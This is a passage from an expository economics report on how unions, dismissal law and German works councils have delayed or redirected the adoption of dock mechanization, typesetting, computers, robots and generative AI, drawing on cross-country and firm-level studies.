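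In October 1960, the union agreed to give up many of these rules and let employers bring in machines. In return, the employers promised to pay about $29 million over five and a half years. The money funded early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income of 35 hours' pay a week in case the new methods left too little work. Employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of mechanization.

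Cargo handled per hour of work rose by about 40% over the next five years. Most of the early gain came from dropping the old rules, since containers still carried only a small part of the cargo. The deal was cheap for the employers. Trade grew so much that the income guarantee was never needed, and in 1966 the union and the employers divided the unspent money among the men.

The 1960 agreement resembled automation through attrition, with employers paying older workers to leave sooner. It had the same weakness, because men who were not fully registered got none of the guarantees. It also did not end the dispute. In 1971 the union began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, partly over who would pack the containers, and dock unions still bargain over automation today. But the agreement shows that a union strong enough to block a technology can also speed up its adoption, if the employer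 will share the gains and the workers trust the guarantee.

British newspapers were slow to let journalists typeset their own articles. By the mid-1970s, computers allowed journalists to type straight into the typesetting system, so newspapers no longer needed printers to retype the articles. In London, however, the printers' union decided who could work in the composing room, and even a short stoppage was expensive because a newspaper could not sell today's edition tomorrow. The owners of *The Times* shut the paper from December 1978 to November 1979 to try to win new working arrangements. When it reopened, printers were still typing in the journalists' copy.

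In January 1986, about 5,500 employees of Rupert Murdoch's News International went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, which it had secretly equipped with new technology. British law allowed an employer to dismiss strikers without facing unfair dismissal claims, provided it dismissed all of them, and the company owed them no redundancy pay. Laws passed since 1980 had also made it riskier for other unions to help. The strike collapsed in February 1987, and within a few years the other national papers had adopted the technology too.

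A comparison with New York suggests how long the union delayed the change in London. In 1974, New York's printers' union accepted automation at two major newspapers in exchange for lifetime job guarantees, and *The New York Times* stopped using metal type in 1978. London was roughly eight years behind, although the cities differed in more than their unions. London is the clearest of the three cases in which organized workers delayed a technology that was ready to use.

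Dismissal law had little to do with the London papers' delay. British rules were fairly lenient, and the printers' power came from their control over hiring and their ability to stop the presses, which the OECD's employment protection score would not have measured. That power also made the eventual change more abrupt. The London papers had put off a decade of gradual adjustment, which News International then made in a few days. Someone measuring adoption in 1985 would have predicted a much slower change.

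### Computers in Europe and the United States

The evidence on computers covers many more firms. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour worked rose by 85% in the United States and 29% in Europe, according to Bick and colleagues. Earlier research linked the gap partly to American firms' greater investment in information technology.

In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested whether Europe lagged behind the United States in IT because of conditions in Europe or because of how European firms were run. They compared British workplaces taken over by American multinationals with those taken over by other multinationals. After the takeover, the American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers. Both groups operated under British law, so differences between national labor laws cannot explain the result. The researchers attributed it mainly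 to how American firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss people. According to Bick and colleagues, these management differences accounted for most of the American lead in both IT investment and the returns on it, and management is also associated with AI use today.

This is strong evidence that labor law is not the only cause, but it does not rule out labor law as one of the causes. Part of a firm's management score depends on how quickly it moves or dismisses weak performers, and managers have more freedom to do that in Britain than in Italy or Germany. An American owner might not have been able to run a French site in the same way.

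A 2018 study by Gilbert Cette and co-authors found that in 14 rich countries between 1988 and 2007, stricter employment protection law was associated with less investment in IT, and even less in research and development, relative to other kinds of capital. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to the uncertain returns on new technology, much as Saint-Paul did for new products, but accept that job security could also increase such investment through its effect on training.

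Both findings can be true. If strict law makes firms buy fewer computers and poor management makes them use the computers badly, a country with both problems falls further behind than either study alone would suggest. Neither result shows how long any delay lasted. Lower IT investment could mean that firms bought the same systems a few years later or never bought them.

### Generative AI and the old lags

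Cette and colleagues note that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies of comparable breadth. In surveys from August 2024, less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 39% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, whereas about 20% used the internet two years after it opened to the general public. The lead was much smaller at work. About 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM introduced its personal computer.

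AI has since pulled ahead at work too. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used it, a share that computers reached only in the early 1990s, about a decade after the IBM PC came out. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Bick and colleagues modeled their question on a government survey's question about computers. It may understate AI's lead, since the computer figure includes people who used terminals connected to older, larger machines.

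AI spread quickly partly because users needed little new equipment. An office in 1984 had to buy a computer for thousands of dollars, while a worker in 2023 could open a chatbot in a browser. In this respect, AI is closer to 4G, which ran largely on existing masts and phones, than to electric power or the telephone.

Extending the trend in past lags to AI gives impossible or contradictory results. If the lag falls by 4.3 years per decade from the personal computer's 14, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag of minus seven years. Fink and colleagues fit a curve that can never fall below zero. Their equation for all technologies gives a lag of about eight years for 2022, but their equation for technologies invented after 1990 gives about a year and a half. The second equation is based on only three generations of mobile networks. The choice of 2022 as a starting date for AI is also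 arbitrary, since researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s.

In 1999, David and Wright warned against using the history of electricity to predict the path of computers, as people were then doing. They argued that how a technology spreads depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make, so the early parts of two adoption curves may look alike by coincidence.

The reasons for the old delays are a better guide to AI adoption than their length. A factory that ran its old shafts with an electric motor counted as electrified, even though most of the gain was still to come. A bank whose loan officers use AI only as a chatbot is at a similar point. Letting AI decide on loans would mean redesigning the approval process, connecting the system to the bank's records and working out who answers for mistakes. That could take years, though probably fewer than it took to rebuild factories,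 because AI can write much of the software needed to connect it to other systems.

Jobs come under threat mainly at this later stage. London's print workers had no reason to object to journalists using computers until the computers made their own jobs unnecessary. High chatbot use in a country with strict dismissal law is therefore weak evidence that the law does not slow AI down.

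## What comparisons of countries show about dismissal law and AI use

Firms in countries with stricter dismissal law tend to use less AI. Two studies published in 2026 found this pattern, and an older one found it for industrial robots. Whether the law is the reason is much less clear, because strict and lenient countries also differ in income, management and mix of firms.

### A survey of nearly 15,000 firms

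Canton took the answers of nearly 15,000 firms to a 2025 Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's single-topic surveys, and matched each firm with its country's OECD score for collective dismissal. That part of the score suits the question, since a firm that reorganizes around AI may want to cut many posts at once. For each technology, Canton estimated the probability that a firm uses it:

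P(use) = Φ(a + b × EPL + c × X + u)

EPL is the country's score, and X is the firm's characteristics, such as productivity, industry, size, exports and access to skilled staff. u covers whatever else firms in the same country have in common, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Canton needs u because dismissal law varies only between countries. Data on another thousand Italian firms would improve the estimate for Italy but add little evidence about strict dismissal law in general. The method also assumes that the other national differences in u are unrelated to dismissal law, which is open to doubt.

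The table gives the average change in the probability of use, in percentage points, for 12,096 firms.

| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter collective-dismissal rules | −9.5 | −1.9 (not significant) | −9.9 |
| Being a start-up | +17.1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
| Being a scale-up (a fast-growing firm) | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

If the score is on its usual scale from 0 to 6, a firm in a country that scores one point stricter is 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI. That is a very large difference, since only about 13% of Dutch firms in the survey use AI.

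The cloud result fits Canton's argument that dismissal costs matter mainly for technologies that require reorganization, but the digital-security result does not fit easily. Firewalls and access controls rarely make anyone redundant, yet their link with dismissal law is slightly stronger than AI's. Even if good security requires new procedures and a different IT department, so does moving to the cloud, which also leaves less work for the people who ran the firm's own servers.

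Part of the AI coefficient may therefore reflect some other feature of countries with strict dismissal law that slows their firms' adoption of several technologies. General backwardness in IT cannot fully explain the coefficient, because firms in these countries would then lag in cloud computing too. How much of the AI result remains depends on which technology is the right benchmark for one that dismissal law should not affect. Subtracting the coefficient for digital security leaves nothing, while subtracting the one for cloud computing leaves 7.6 points.

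### Large firms and young firms

The pattern by firm size is better evidence for Canton's explanation. AI use rises steeply with firm size in countries with lenient dismissal rules, and less steeply in countries where reorganizing is expensive. Among small and medium-sized firms, AI use differs much less between countries than it does among large firms. One would expect this if the cost of cutting each post grows with firm size.

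Bick and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of workers. In the United States, 53% of workers at sites with more than 250 employees use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26% at sites with fewer than ten. Use also rises steeply with site size in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, but less steeply in Germany, France and Italy. At the smallest sites, Americans are not consistently more likely than Europeans to use AI.

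The Netherlands is an awkward case because restructuring there costs about 2.6 annual salaries per worker, roughly the same as in Germany. Large and small firms also differ in ways other than their exposure to dismissal law. For instance, good management probably matters more for introducing AI in a firm of 5,000 people than in a firm of five.

Start-ups are 17.1 percentage points more likely to use AI than comparable older firms. This average covers all the countries together, so it cannot show whether start-ups in countries with strict dismissal laws are as likely to use AI as those in countries with lenient ones. Start-ups are also ahead in cloud computing and security, so part of their lead in AI probably comes from having no old systems to replace.

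Even the ranking of countries depends on the survey. Canton uses the 13% figure to argue that Dutch firms lag behind others in Europe. But Bick and colleagues report that about 34% of Dutch firms in Eurostat's survey used AI in 2025, one of the highest rates in Europe. Eurostat excludes the smallest firms, which raises the Dutch figure, but it raises every other country's figure too. In a comparison of a few dozen countries at most, misplacing several of them could noticeably change the result.

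### Comparing industries within each country

Cette and colleagues controlled for many of the differences between countries. Their data show the share of firms using AI in each of 24 industries in 15 EU countries, for four years between 2021 and 2025.

Denmark and Greece differ in dismissal law, but also in income, schooling, trust and much else. A statistical model can control for these other differences by giving each country its own constant, which absorbs whatever affects all its industries equally. But the constant also absorbs the average effect of dismissal law, because the same law applies throughout the country.

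The way around this is to look for industries that the law affects more than others. Where staff turnover is high, firms hire and dismiss more people, so strict rules should cost them more. If dismissal law holds back AI, strict countries should fall furthest behind in those industries. Here is an invented example:

| Share of firms using AI | Low-turnover industry | High-turnover industry | Difference |
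|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient country | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
| Strict country | 12% | 8% | −4 points |

The method uses only the change in the gap between the two industries, because the strict country's lower AI use in both could have many causes. The gap goes from +2 points to −4 in the strict country, which suggests that strict law reduces AI use by six points more in the high-turnover industry than in the other.

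Turnover in Italy is itself partly a result of Italian dismissal law, and it could also change because of AI. Cette and colleagues therefore used each industry's turnover in the United States in 2018. American law interferes little with dismissal, so these figures indicate roughly how much firms in an industry would hire and dismiss if they were free to. The last step is to multiply the two numbers. With a turnover of 0.2, the product is 0.6 in a country with an EPL score of 3 and 0.2 in a country with a score of 1. The model is then

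AI use = δ × (EPL × US turnover) + other factors + constants for country, industry and year

and a negative δ means that strict law and high turnover together go with less AI.

| Outcome | δ, 2021–2025 | δ, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Index of AI adoption across seven technologies (eight in 2025) | −0.492 | −0.602 |
| Share of firms using three or more AI technologies | −0.541 | −0.700 |
| Share of firms using no AI | +0.222 (not significant) | +0.308 (not significant) |

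These coefficients are in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in the product goes with a drop of about 6 percentage points in the share of firms using three or more AI technologies, which averaged 7.6%. If two industries' turnover differs by 10 percentage points, then in a country one point stricter, the share would fall by about 4 percentage points more in the high-turnover industry than in the other.

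Dismissal law has no clear link with whether firms use AI at all, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The lack of a clear link makes sense, because an insurer can start using a transcription tool without changing anyone's job. An insurer that uses AI for documents, decisions and customer calls, however, has probably begun to reorganize.

This is hard to reconcile with Canton's result, which does concern whether firms use AI at all. Other national differences may account for part of Canton's 9.5 points, since the link is no longer clear once the model includes a separate constant for each country. Or dismissal law may discourage AI about equally in every industry, which the method of Cette and colleagues cannot detect.

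### How far to trust the turnover method

The results held when Cette and colleagues replaced turnover with two other measures of exposure, added separate constants for every country in every year, and left out countries and industries one at a time. Leaving out single industries is a weaker check than it sounds, because three of the 24 industries are information and communication businesses, which combine very high turnover with some of the highest AI use, and at least two of them always remain in the sample.

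A more basic problem is that high turnover can also make dismissal law matter less. A hotel that loses a third of its staff every year can replace receptionists with check-in software without dismissing anyone. If firms mostly adjusted through attrition, strict law should matter least in high-turnover industries, yet Cette and colleagues found the opposite. Either attrition is less useful in practice than the hotel example implies, or the coefficient partly reflects something else. It may reflect rules on temporary contracts, which the EPL score in this study also covers, because high-turnover industries probably depend more on those contracts.

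Cette and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces but does not eliminate the risk of confusing cause and effect. They also found that industries with more IT training and more investment in management and organization used more AI.

### Industrial robots

The data on robots go back further and count machines instead of relying on firms' own reports. Traverso and colleagues studied how robot density changed between 2006 and 2016 in eight groups of industries outside services. They measured dismissal law with a University of Cambridge index that scores nine features from 0 to 1.

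In an industry of median capital intensity, a country with dismissal law one standard deviation stricter added fewer robots per worker, a shortfall of about 70% of the average increase. In very capital-intensive industries, the shortfall was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The sample is small, with 109 country-industry pairs.

Traverso and colleagues also separated rules that restrict dismissal itself from rules that only prescribe a procedure. Only the restrictions had a consistently clear link with robots, which would suggest that the risk of having to keep workers on deters firms but paperwork does not. However, procedures may matter too, because the estimate for them in the fullest model was also large and negative, though very imprecise.

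They suspect the relationship could change as machines improve. The tendency of strict law to favor robots in capital-intensive industries was stronger in 2011–2016 than in the five years before, perhaps because newer robots were better substitutes for workers. If this continued, strict law might eventually speed up automation. But the negative overall link grew by a similar proportion, from −14.0 to −23.6, while the offsetting coefficient rose from 4.0 to 6.2. The simplest explanation is that firms everywhere were installing robots faster, which magnified both coefficients.

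### Management and encouragement

In the United States, 43% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in Europe. Bick and colleagues explain some of this gap by differences between the two workforces, which is the main alternative to explaining it by dismissal law. More Americans may work in the kinds of jobs and firms where AI use is common in every country.

To measure this, Bick and colleagues split each country's gap into two parts:

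gap = (X_Europe − X_US) × β_US + X_Europe × (β_Europe − β_US)

X is the share of workers in each category of education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size, and β is how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use. The first part is how much American AI use would change if the United States had the European mix of workers and firms. It accounts for 55% of the average gap of 10.9 points. Industry, occupation and firm size make up two thirds of this part, and demographics make up the rest. For Sweden, differences in this mix explain the whole gap.

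Whether employers encourage workers to use AI accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap. Composition and encouragement together explain more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and 67% in Britain. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those not encouraged.

Employers encourage AI use more where they reward good performance and act on poor performance. The link between management and AI use does not depend on differences in national law, because it also appears within Britain. In 2023, 20% of the best-managed tenth of British firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth.

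### A rival explanation or a channel?

Differences in composition and employer encouragement account for the gap, but dismissal law could still contribute to it by making employers less likely to encourage AI use. A manager who cannot turn saved hours into lower staff costs has less reason to push people to save time.

Suppose strict dismissal law cut the share of workers whose employers encourage AI use from 50% to 30%. If 47% of encouraged workers use AI and 10% of the others do, overall use would fall by 7.4 percentage points. An analysis that included encouragement as a variable would attribute the entire drop to encouragement, even though the law had caused it.

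If strict dismissal law keeps firms small or shrinks risky industries, part of the 55% attributed to composition is also an effect of the law. Even the management questions overlap with dismissal law, since one of them, as in the earlier research on computers, was whether the employer acts on poor performance.

But encouragement is probably more than a channel through which labor law affects AI use. The British firms differed tenfold in AI use under the same national law. Encouraging someone to try a chatbot also costs little and threatens few jobs at first, so severance pay is not an obvious reason for a German employer to hold back. And encouragement may partly result from AI use, because employers notice what their staff are already doing and workers who use AI are more likely to remember being encouraged to.

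AI use at home provides a useful check, because dismissal law should hardly affect it. Demirer (2026) points out in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* that 61% of American workers use generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. The European average is about 49%, so the gap at home is about 12 percentage points, slightly larger than the gap at work.

Europeans trail Americans by a larger proportion at work than at home. If the proportion were the same, about 35% of Europeans would use AI for their jobs instead of 32%. By this rough estimate, only 3 points of the 11-point gap are specific to the workplace, and those 3 include the effects of both management and labor law. The workplace-specific part could be larger, because people who learn to use AI at work may then use it at home too.

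All of this evidence is about workers' own use of generative AI, and Demirer notes that many workers use it without their employer's approval. Encouragement could therefore explain nearly all of the gap in chatbot use even if dismissal law affects how many decisions firms hand over entirely to AI.

### Data protection

Privacy law also differs between the United States and Europe, and one could easily mistake its effects for those of dismissal law. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the main regulatory cause was the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), rather than the newer AI Act.

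These delays seem too few to explain much of the gap in workers' AI use. Roughly nine in ten models reached the EU without delay, and Europeans could use older models while they waited for the rest. The GDPR's effect on what firms do with their own data may matter more. According to Demirer, European firms' IT use fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the GDPR took effect.

The GDPR could account for part of the gap between the United States and Europe. But it applies in Denmark as much as in Italy, so it cannot easily explain the results of Cette and colleagues, who compare 15 EU countries. Their country constants also remove differences in how national regulators enforce the GDPR, unless enforcement falls hardest on high-turnover industries. The GDPR could more easily distort Canton's comparison, which includes countries outside the EU.

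Firms' worries about privacy also seem to matter less than they did. Between 2021 and 2024, fewer firms used several kinds of AI in industries where concerns about law, ethics and privacy were common. By 2025, a lack of skills, suitable data and compatible systems predicted this better than those concerns did.

### The trade unions' reading

The trade union committee TUAC reads the research on dismissal law differently. In its view, strict protection mainly changes how employment adjusts. Firms hire less in uncertain times but also cut fewer jobs in recessions, and the two effects largely cancel out. TUAC also cites an Italian study of firms with more than 15 employees, which face stricter dismissal rules than smaller firms. Workers in the larger firms often moved between jobs more. If that is typical, a law that is strict on paper does not necessarily make a workforce hard to change.

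TUAC also argues that firms' willingness to take risks depends more on finance, management and ownership than on job protection. The results on management and AI use support this. But TUAC offers little evidence on AI itself. Its comparison of countries' AI investment has no controls and does not cover AI use, so it is weaker than the studies by Canton and by Cette and colleagues.

One of TUAC's own examples suggests that looser rules can help firms. After Italy weakened protection at larger firms in 2015, productivity there rose by an average of 1% a year over five years. TUAC objects that labor's share of income fell, so the gains went to employers. That may be a good reason to keep strict protection, but it does not show that protection has no effect on how firms operate.

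### What would count as causal evidence

None of these studies observes firms changing their use of AI after a reform of dismissal law. Such reforms are rare. In the Cambridge index, only about 3% of the variation from 2006 to 2016 came from changes within countries, and the rest from lasting differences between them. AI became common in firms only after 2023, so few reforms are recent enough to study.

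Manera and Uccioli used changes in employment protection to study innovation, and the University of Marburg working paper used them to study employment, with 164,048 yearly observations of firms. Applying the same designs to AI use would be far more convincing than another comparison of strict and lenient countries. Spain, which restricted temporary contracts in 2021, is a possible case. But Eurostat's AI data start that same year, so there is almost no data from before the reform, and the reform did not mainly concern dismissal.

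Researchers could also compare firms just below and just above the size at which dismissal rules change. Italian firms with 14 and 16 employees have the same privacy law, the same banks and, on average, similar managers, but different dismissal rules. If AI use dropped just above the threshold, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to check that ambitious firms were not deliberately staying below it. The result would also apply only to small firms, whereas Canton found the biggest differences among large ones.

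For large firms, the best evidence would probably come from inside multinational companies. The study of American takeovers in Britain compared different owners under the same law, but one could also follow a single owner under different laws. For example, a banking group might give its Danish, German and Italian branches the same loan-approval system in the same month. The software, budget and senior managers would be the same, and the bank's records would show how many loans the system decided without human review, which no national survey measures.

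If the Danish branches delegated most small-loan decisions to AI within a year and the Italian ones took four, dismissal law would be a plausible reason. Local managers, customers or regulators might also differ, so the researchers should compare how quickly the branches adopted a second tool that threatened nobody's job, such as one that transcribes meetings. If the Italian branches were just as slow to adopt that tool, dismissal law would be a poor explanation.

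## What comparisons of companies show about works councils and worker seats on boards

Companies in the same country share dismissal law, privacy law and courts, so comparisons between them are easier to interpret than comparisons between countries. In Germany, some companies have a works council or employees on the supervisory board, and others have neither. Works councils and employee board members could both affect a new AI system before anyone's job is at risk, and a works council can bargain over how the company uses it.

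German employees may elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but only 7% of workplaces had one in 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. Those are mostly large workplaces, so councils still represent one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996.

### From plan to works agreement

If the bank that wants software to advise its loan officers has a works council, the council could have more than a dozen rights in such a project, according to the law firm Covington's guide for employers, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

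While the bank is still planning, it must tell the council what the software does, what it is for and how it will affect staff, and then discuss those effects. The council can bring in an outside expert at the bank's expense, and it can go to court if the bank withholds information. But these are only rights to information and consultation, so the bank may ignore the council's objections once it has heard them.

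The council's power comes mainly from a clause in Germany's *Works Constitution Act* that gives it a right of codetermination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' conduct or performance. The courts have read "designed" to cover any software an employer could use for monitoring, as the law firm alliance Ius Laboris explains, and about 80% of IT applications can reveal something about how their users behave or perform. The bank's software records which officer handled each application and how often each officer rejected its advice, so the bank needs the council's agreement before using it. The bank also needs agreement on any rules for how staff must use the software, and on measures to protect their health.

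If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, according to the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. The bank and the council each appoint the same number of members and jointly choose a neutral chair, often a labor judge. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labor court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If that vote is tied, the board deliberates again and the chair votes too, which usually settles the matter. The board must weigh the company's interests against those of its staff, and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge the ruling in court on the ground that the board exceeded its discretion.

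The council's veto is therefore temporary. It stops the bank from acting alone, but the conciliation board can still allow the software on conditions the council dislikes. Much of the council's bargaining power comes from delay. Covington warns that conciliation often holds up projects substantially, which gives the bank a reason to make concessions early. If the bank goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labor court to suspend the software, and a court may rule that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it.

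Most negotiations end in a works agreement, a written contract that applies directly to the employees of the workplace. For the loan software, it might list the permitted uses, the data the bank may record, who may see those records and when the bank must delete them. It might also forbid managers to use an officer's rejection rate in appraisals, guarantee training, and require new talks before an update adds functions. Negotiating these terms delays the software, but some of them also change how it is used. An officer whose boss cannot see the rejection rate is freer to overrule the software, so its role is more likely to remain advisory.

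The council's rights differ a good deal by subject.

| Subject | What the council can demand | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a new AI system | Information and discussion | The employer |
| Software that could monitor staff | An agreement before use | The conciliation board |
| Criteria for assessing or selecting staff | An agreement before use | The conciliation board |
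| Whether to cut or reorganize a department | Negotiations | The employer |
| Compensation for the employees affected | A social plan | The conciliation board |

These rules give the council less influence as the bank automates more of its lending. While officers work with the software, it records what they do, so the council can insist on an agreement. If the software decides all small loans alone, it has less of the officers' conduct to record. The council can then make the bank negotiate over the job cuts and pay compensation, but it cannot veto the cuts. German law could delay software that advises loan officers longer than software that replaces them, although replacing them costs the bank more.

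Decisions about staff are an exception. A German employer that wants to use AI to filter job applicants or choose whom to lay off needs an agreement with the works council on the selection criteria, even if a person reviews each case. The council therefore has much more say over the use of AI in hiring and dismissal than in credit, pricing or purchasing.

The veto can be narrower elsewhere. In Austria, employers need the council's consent for monitoring systems that affect human dignity, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). That test is harder to meet than one that covers any software capable of monitoring someone. The EU's AI Act adds only a requirement that employers inform employees' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Employers do not need the representatives' approval under the Act.

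German employers want to weaken the veto. In September 2026, their main association asked for negotiation deadlines and the right to act alone in urgent cases until the conciliation board rules. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that delaying digitalization eventually leads to job losses. The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). The governing coalition also wants companies to introduce AI faster and expects employers and unions to propose how. In December, the two sides agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

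### Digital equipment in 2016

Some independent evidence supports employers' claim that works councils are slow, though employers have an obvious interest in saying so. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) used a 2016 survey of about 15,300 workplaces by the German research institute IAB. Respondents rated their workplace's automation and digital technology from 1 to 10 against others in the same industry.

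After Genz and colleagues accounted for size, industry, competition, workforce make-up and other differences, workplaces with councils were less well equipped than those without, averaging 5.8 points against 6.1. The gap stayed at 0.3 points when they gave more weight to the workplaces without councils that most resembled those with them. Before these adjustments, workplaces with councils were better equipped, but they were also much larger.

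That difference is small on a ten-point scale. It disappeared among workplaces with more than 500 employees, but that group had only 173 workplaces, so the true gap there could be 0.3 points or more in either direction. The survey therefore doesn't show whether councils matter at the large firms where Canton found the biggest differences between countries.

The gap also depended on the share of jobs that were physically demanding. Among workplaces with no such jobs, those with councils were 0.4 points behind. The gap narrowed as the share rose and, by these estimates, closed at about 85%. Among workplaces where every job was physically demanding, those with councils were slightly ahead, at 5.7 against 5.6. But only 46 workplaces had all physically demanding jobs, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after the reweighting.

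The result was firmer for a separate question about how intensively workplaces had considered digital technology. Where more than roughly 45% of the workforce had strenuous jobs, workplaces with councils had considered it more intensively than those without, and the difference remained after the reweighting. Plausibly, councils raise the subject when a machine could spare people strenuous work. That would be redirection, although the evidence is stronger for what companies discussed than for what they bought.

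Like the older findings on IT investment, a survey from a single year cannot distinguish a delay from a lasting difference. Employees might also elect councils because they expect automation, which would reverse cause and effect. This is less likely because the basic pattern held among workplaces where both the workplace and its council dated from before 1996, but Genz and colleagues still decline to draw a causal conclusion. The technologies studied, such as cloud services and networked machines, also predate generative AI.

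### Who stays when robots arrive

With data on robots, researchers can follow individual workers before and after a plant automates. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) tracked 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. About half of the workers were in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The researchers matched each of them with a similar worker in a plant that had never used robots. Both plants had to be in the same industry, and either both or neither had a works council.

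Let D be the change in workers' chance of still being at a plant that installed robots, minus the change for their matches at plants that did not. The council's role is then

effect of a council = D (plants with a council) − D (plants without one)

The subtraction removes effects that councils have regardless of robots, such as lower staff turnover. The result still reflects other differences between the two groups of plants, such as better management, if these also affect how robots change people's jobs.

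In plants with a council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant adopted robots, but robots made no such difference in plants without one. Four points is a lot, given that about 12% of all workers had left within three years. Workers aged 55 and over gained most from having a council, because those who lost their jobs had trouble finding another. Among workers in routine manual jobs who stayed, wages did about 3.5% better with a council, mainly because plants without one cut their pay.

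Councils made a difference only where replacement workers were easy to find. Where labor was scarce, plants kept their staff with or without a council. If AI makes some skills plentiful, employers will have less reason to keep workers who have them, so councils could matter more.

Plants with works councils hired fewer new people while they automated, so part of the burden fell on people who did not already work there. Total employment followed about the same trend as in plants without councils. This resembles the insurer that moves its claims handlers into vacant posts and stops recruiting.

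Councils did not seem to delay the adoption of robots. Plants with a council were as likely as comparable plants to use robots, and those that adopted them had about as many per worker. But the share of robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher in plants with a council. Such robots tend to be larger and more productive. The share of workers who received training was already about 5 percentage points higher in these plants before the robots came, and the gap widened to nearly 15 points during adoption. Their lead in output per worker grew from about 12% to 30%.

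Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes it more expensive to displace people, so a plant skips robots that would barely pay off and buys better ones. By itself, this should have led fewer plants with councils to buy robots at all, but the researchers found no sign of that. Perhaps training and cooperation made robots more profitable and offset the extra cost. The plants with councils may also have been better run from the start. Findeisen and colleagues call this comparison of plants descriptive, unlike their tracking of workers.

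The robot data are the best evidence that a labor institution can redirect a technology without slowing its adoption. They also show that redirection need not lead to machines that assist people. Fenced robots work apart from the staff. Cheaper robots are more often built to work alongside them, but these were, if anything, rarer in plants with councils. Workers in these plants kept their jobs mainly because their employers retrained them instead of letting them go.

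The surveillance clause in German law gives works councils more power over office software, including AI tools, than over robots, because software can log everything its users do, while a robot behind a fence records little about any individual. AI also does less than robots for workers whose main complaint is heavy lifting. Both differences could help explain why councils were associated with less digital equipment in 2016 but not with fewer robots. If so, the robot results understate how much councils could delay AI.

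### AI in firms that all have a council

The most detailed figures on AI come from telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 50% of the German companies surveyed used at least one AI application in regular operation in 2024. In 2025, 62% did, and another 12% were running pilot projects. The institute surveyed managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and works council members at more than half of them.

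Every company in the sample had a works council, so the survey cannot show what difference a council makes. The figures are also not typical of Germany, because the sample left out companies with fewer than 50 employees, included a large share with more than 250, and concentrated on industries where AI has obvious uses. The 62% figure does show that councils seldom keep AI out altogether, but they may still delay it. The same companies might have started a year earlier without a council.

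Part of the increase may reflect a change in the sample. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, AI use rose only from 45% to 49% in IT departments and from 16% to 17% in human resources, but it rose from 30% to 41% in research and development. These figures include pilot projects.

Works agreements about AI have spread later than AI itself. The number of companies with an agreement specifically about AI rose from 4 to 31, which is still only about 13% of the 233 companies where Krzywdzinski and Wotschack interviewed council members in 2025. Among companies surveyed twice, the number rose from 2 to 12. Most companies that use AI have no such agreement. Some rely on older agreements about IT in general, which also became more common. Others may have introduced AI without involving the council, regardless of what the law requires.

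About half of the councils work cooperatively with management on new technology. In 2025, 53% took part in introducing it and 44% in monitoring its use, but only 35% helped plan it, the stage when companies make the main design choices. The other half, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack write, have to fight repeatedly even for rights the law guarantees them. Many councils are also poorly prepared. Only 37% of council members said management had told them enough to understand the AI in use, up from 25% a year earlier, and just 17% of the councils had used their right to an outside expert on AI.

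Works councils and companies increasingly disagree about what counts as AI. This was a point of contention for 28% of the councils in 2025, up from 22% in 2024. The definition determines when the company must pay for the expert.

The delay may shrink after a company's first AI agreement, which has to settle what the software may record and who may see the records. Later projects can reuse many of those terms. But if the agreement requires new talks for every update, the delay will recur often, because AI products change often. The Weizenbaum figures include the number of agreements but not the months companies spent negotiating them. Comparing how long similar projects took in cooperative and conflict-ridden companies would give better evidence about delay than the adoption rate does.

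The survey has more to say about what companies do with the time AI saves. Among those that use AI and report productivity gains, managers named the following uses in 2025, often several at once:

| Use of the productivity gain | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More challenging jobs | 68% |
| Lower work intensity | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

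Two in five companies cut staff. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack stress that this is a minority, but it is a large one for companies with a works council and fairly strict dismissal law, especially this early in AI adoption. The figure does not distinguish dismissals from attrition. And because the data include no companies without councils, it is impossible to tell whether councils steered the gains toward shorter hours or German managers would have done so anyway.

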